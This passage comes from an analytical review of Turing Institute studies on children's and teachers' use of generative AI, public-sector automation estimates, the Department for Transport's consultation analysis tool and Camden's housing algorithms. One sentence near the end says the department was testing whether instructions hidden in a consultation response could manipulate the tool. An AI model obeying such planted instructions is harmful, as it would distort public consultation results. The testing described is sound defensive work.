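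The sample also leaves out some older children, because parents with more than one child aged 8 to 12 had to choose the youngest. Weighting by age corrects the share of 12-year-olds in the results, but those with a sibling aged 8 to 11 are still missing.

The project also asked children directly, rather than through their parents, in three days of workshops with 40 children aged 9 to 11 at two state schools in Scotland, according to the Alan Turing Institute's briefing. In the survey, 68% of child users found generative AI exciting, compared with about a quarter of non-users. In the workshops, many children became less positive after trying it. Children of colour were often upset that the tools did not produce pictures that looked like them, and many children worried about AI's effect on the environment. The survey result may therefore mean mainly that keen children take up AI and disappointed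 ones stop, rather than that using it makes children like it. The workshops were too small to show how common disappointment is, but the researchers could watch children's opinions change, which a single survey does not allow.

### What worries parents and teachers

Parents' most common concerns about generative AI were that it might show their children inappropriate content (82%) or inaccurate information (77%). Almost as many feared that their child would trust it too much (76%) or share personal information (73%). Only 41% were concerned about cheating at school, although this rose to 51% among parents whose children used AI.

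Teachers shared the worry about trust, with 72% concerned about the effect on pupils' critical thinking and 49% about the effect on their wellbeing. They were more positive about AI for pupils with additional learning needs, and 64% called it a great tool for supporting them. Two thirds of the teachers used generative AI in their own work, and 71% of those did so through a personal account. In the Department for Education's random sample of teachers in England in November 2024, only 50% used it, so the teachers recruited through Prolific may be unusually keen on AI. Teachers who used AI worried less about critical thinking than those who did not (65% against 81%), which suggests that a more typical sample would be more worried.

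Hashem and colleagues asked the 397 teachers who knew of pupils using generative AI for schoolwork what those pupils used it for. Of these teachers, 57% (about 23% of all the teachers surveyed) said that pupils handed in AI-generated work as their own. The report's key findings wrongly state that, according to teachers, more than half of the students who use generative AI for schoolwork submit its work as their own. A teacher could give this answer after catching one pupil, so the survey doesn't show how many pupils cheat.

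Hashem and colleagues also contrast the teachers' reports with the parents' relative lack of concern about cheating. But the parents had children aged 8 to 12, while many of the teachers taught teenagers. Among teachers of 14- to 16-year-olds, 70% knew of pupils using AI for schoolwork, compared with 21% of those teaching 7- to 11-year-olds. The parents may have been right that cheating was not yet much of a problem at their children's age.

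## Estimates of AI's potential and tools built with public bodies

In the surveys, people described their own use of AI. In two other studies, Esnaashari and colleagues broke public sector work into tasks and judged how many AI could help with. They estimated that generative AI could support 41% of public sector working time, and that 84% of the more complex transactions between citizens and central government are highly automatable. Civil servants have so far reported much smaller savings. Esnaashari also worked on tools for two public bodies, the Department for Transport and Camden. The department has published a detailed evaluation of its tool, but little is known about the work with Camden.

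### How much working time generative AI could support

*Mapping the potential* (Onslow, Poletaev and colleagues, 2025) uses diaries from a pilot survey by the Office for National Statistics (ONS). In February 2024, 1,915 public sector workers in Great Britain recorded what they did over two 24-hour periods, according to Nguyen's *Working time in the public sector* (2025). They noted their main activity and anything they did alongside it, and the ONS collected diaries only for days they worked.

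The researchers then scored each of 91 activities from 0 to 1 for how much generative AI could reduce the time people spend on it. They considered how complex the activity was, how much it involved dealing with people and how much errors would matter, as Werner (2025) explains in *Report Finds Generative AI Could Support 41% of Public Sector Work*. They adapted their scoring rules from a 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician’s Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity* (2025). That study counted a task as exposed to AI if a language model could at least halve the time it took without making the result worse.

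Finally, the researchers combined the scores with the average time spent on each activity. If they weighted each score by time, the share of time that AI could support is Σ(*s* × *t*) / Σ*t*, where *s* is an activity's score and *t* is the average number of minutes spent on it.

Teachers spend nearly 100 minutes a day planning lessons, and AI could support up to 75% of this work, according to a government announcement reproduced by Microsoft. That is up to about 75 minutes, or 16% of an eight-hour day. The researchers' figure for education as a whole is 49%. For a teacher to reach that, AI would need to support about 42% of the other 380 minutes.

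The averages have to cover the whole workforce. The Office for National Statistics reports that people who did records management as a main activity spent 2 hours 42 minutes a day on it, but that group includes full-time records managers. Applying the figure to all workers would greatly exaggerate how much filing the public sector does.

Education had the highest share and healthcare had the lowest, at 33%. The share was 38% for frontline workers and 46% for others. Onslow and colleagues advise particular care with decisions that could affect someone's liberty or wellbeing, and with work that involves sensitive information.

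### The 143 million government transactions

An earlier estimate by Straub and colleagues covers transactions with central government, such as applying for a passport. All eight authors, including Esnaashari, helped decide which tasks each service involves.

The researchers listed 377 services and estimated that they handle 965 million transactions a year. They found recorded volumes for 118 services, mostly from 2017 or earlier, and estimated the rest from visits to each service's web page. These estimates make little difference to the total because the recorded volumes account for 866 million transactions. One service, which checks whether a vehicle is taxed, accounts for more than 600 million.

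The researchers then picked out 201 services that require an administrative decision. Together, these handle about 143 million transactions a year. For each service, at least one researcher read the web page, followed the application process and worked out which tasks government staff would have to do, choosing from an international list of 193.

The researchers scored each service by subtracting its number of non-routine tasks from its number of routine ones and dividing by the total. A service with six routine tasks and two non-routine ones scores (6 − 2)/8, or 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score equals the share of tasks that are routine, which is 0.75 in this example. They counted a service as highly automatable if its rescaled score was 0.75 or higher. Of the 201 services, 149 met this threshold, and they accounted for 84% of all the services' transactions.

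This doesn't mean that AI could take over 84% of the work. The researchers gave every task equal weight, so filing a form counts as much as a long eligibility assessment. They did not consult the staff who run the services or measure how much was already automated. Two of the most common tasks on their list were storing documents on a computer and maintaining a computer filing system, which some online services may already do without staff.

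Straub and colleagues calculate that saving one minute on each highly automatable transaction would free about 2 million hours a year, or around 1,200 years of full-time work. The one-minute saving is an assumption, and even if it is right, the time freed would equal the work of only about 0.2% of a civil service of roughly 500,000 people.

The 84% is also not comparable with the 41% in the later report. It is based on the older idea that computers can take over routine work, but generative AI can also help with less routine work such as planning lessons. Straub and colleagues recognised this and separately graded 20 services with fewer routine tasks, judging that generative AI had medium potential in 14 and high potential in one.

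### Why the savings are smaller

Both percentages are best treated as upper limits on how much time AI could save when the estimates were made. For example, AI might halve 75 minutes of lesson planning, saving a teacher about 37 minutes. If the teacher then spends 15 minutes checking the plan for mistakes, the saving falls to about 22 minutes, and a serious mistake that the teacher misses could waste more time than that.

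The results also depend heavily on who scores the tasks. If another team scored every activity 0.1 higher, the 41% would become 51%. Teachers might score lesson planning lower, because they may need to think a lesson through to teach it well.

Neither estimate deducts the cost of buying a tool, connecting it to existing systems or training staff. The UK Statistics Authority says there is no agreed view of how feasible or costly the improvements would be. In a survey for the same review, 58% of public bodies named cost as a barrier to improving how they were managed, and 41% said they had too little time. Youmna Hashem, a co-author of both studies, told Computer Weekly that the benefits depend on introducing AI effectively and giving staff the training and assurance they need.

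The government announced the 41% figure alongside the results of a trial of Microsoft Copilot with 20,000 civil servants, who reported saving nearly two weeks each per year. That is about 4% of a working year, roughly a tenth of the estimated potential. The trial covered only civil servants and one product, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. AI has improved since, which has probably raised the upper limit, but staff still have to check its work and employers have to pay for it.

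### The Department for Transport's consultation tool

The Department for Transport runs about 55 consultations a year. Sorting the free-text responses by hand can take months and typically uses more than half of a consultation's budget. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) lists Esnaashari as one of seven people, three of them from the Turing, on the team that built a tool to sort the responses.

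The tool uses Google's Gemini models. It goes through the responses several times in different orders, suggesting themes each time, and merges the themes into one list. It also lists rare points that could matter to policy. Officials then read a random sample of responses and add, remove or reword themes. Several models then label every response with the themes it mentions, and the tool keeps a label only if most of the models agree.

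In earlier tests by Francis and colleagues, the best of 20 models found 80% of the themes in real survey answers. A model could not label responses with a theme it had missed, so officials need to check the list of themes before labelling starts. Models also scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher on AI-written answers than on real ones, so testing a tool only on AI-written answers would overstate its performance.

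The department tested the tool in a blind test, where people and the tool analysed the same responses separately, and in live consultations, where officials started from the tool's output and corrected it. The F₁ score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of correct labels that the tool finds with the share of its labels that are correct.

| Measure | Blind test | Live consultations |
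|---|---|---|
| Share of people's themes that the tool found | 75% | 90% |
| Share of the tool's themes that matched people's | 50% | 91% |
| F₁ score for labelling responses | 0.75 | 0.93 |

The live results are probably too favourable because people tend to accept what they are shown, a risk the department acknowledges. In the blind test, half of the tool's themes matched nothing on the human list, yet officials in the live consultations kept about nine in ten. Some of the unmatched themes may have been real points that people had missed, and the department improved the tool between some of the tests. Still, the blind test is the better guide to how well the tool works by itself.

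The department concludes that the tool performs comparably to human experts, but its evidence for this is thin. It compared how often the tool agreed with people and how often people agreed with each other on ten questions. For eight of these, the people were trained crowd-workers recruited through Prolific. In the only blind comparison with professional researchers, the researchers agreed with each other more than with the tool (0.77 against 0.60 on a scale that corrects for chance). That comparison covered only 50 responses, so it is also inconclusive.

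Human review works well for common themes. For 5,000 responses with 15 themes, each appearing in at least 5% of them, the department suggests reading 120. A theme found in 5% of responses has a 0.2% chance (0.95¹²⁰) of being absent from that sample, so officials would probably see all 15. But a point made in 1% of responses would be absent about 30% of the time. The consultation on driving test bookings received about 25,600 responses per question, so officials could read 120 of them and not see a point that 256 people made. For rare points, officials rely much more on the tool's own list.

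The department found no consistent sign that the tool labelled responses less accurately for particular demographic groups. Its main concern was that the tool might misread responses written in poor English, but it tested this on Prolific users, who need reasonable English to take part. The sample also included too few people over 70 or without formal qualifications to analyse those groups, and the department did not test for bias in how the tool generates themes.

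By the time of the evaluation, the tool had analysed about 200,000 responses in four live projects. The department estimates that using it for all consultations would save £1.5 million to £4 million a year. The estimate assumes that people would otherwise analyse every response rigorously, but government sometimes analyses only a sample in large consultations. Compared with sampling, the tool would save less money but cover more responses.

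Think Digital Partners' *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload* (2026) describes the tool as already in use, but the two projects it names, on the national transport strategy and driving test bookings, were pilots in the evaluation. It is unclear how widely the department has used the tool since. When the evaluation was done, the department had not yet published the tool's official transparency record and was still testing whether someone could manipulate the results by hiding instructions in a consultation response.

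### Housing and family support in Camden

The fullest account of the Camden project is AIhub's *AI UK 2024* (2024), a report on the conference session where Esnaashari spoke. Esnaashari explained that demand for social care resources usually exceeds supply, so the council needs a way to decide who receives them first. After reviewing existing algorithms, Esnaashari and colleagues developed one to help decide which homeless people should receive permanent or temporary housing. They hoped to extend the work to other areas of social care.

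The speakers wanted the algorithm to be transparent enough for the council to explain any decision to residents. They also stressed that staff would check its suggestions and have the final say. Separately, the council had worked with the Turing and local residents on a data charter, which sets out how the council should collect, use and share data ethically. No evaluation of the housing algorithm was found, nor any record of the council using it for real decisions.

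Only Esnaashari's Terrapinn biography mentions the work on predicting which families are in trouble, and it gives no method or results. In *Fixing the family support gap*, Doyle describes a Camden model for finding the low-income families most at risk before they reach a crisis, but it is unclear whether the model grew out of Esnaashari's work.

The main risk of such predictions is that a council intrudes on families who don't need its help. What Works for Children's Social Care (2020) raised this concern when it commissioned the Turing and the University of Oxford's Rees Centre to review the ethics of machine learning in children's social care. It warned that these tools could cause active harm if used poorly.

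Even a fairly accurate model can wrongly flag many families, because serious trouble is rare. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 families are heading for a crisis, and that a model catches 80% of them but also flags 10% of the others. It would correctly identify 160 families and wrongly flag 980. Letting staff make the final decision helps less here than in housing, because staff may have to look into a family's affairs to find out that the model was wrong.
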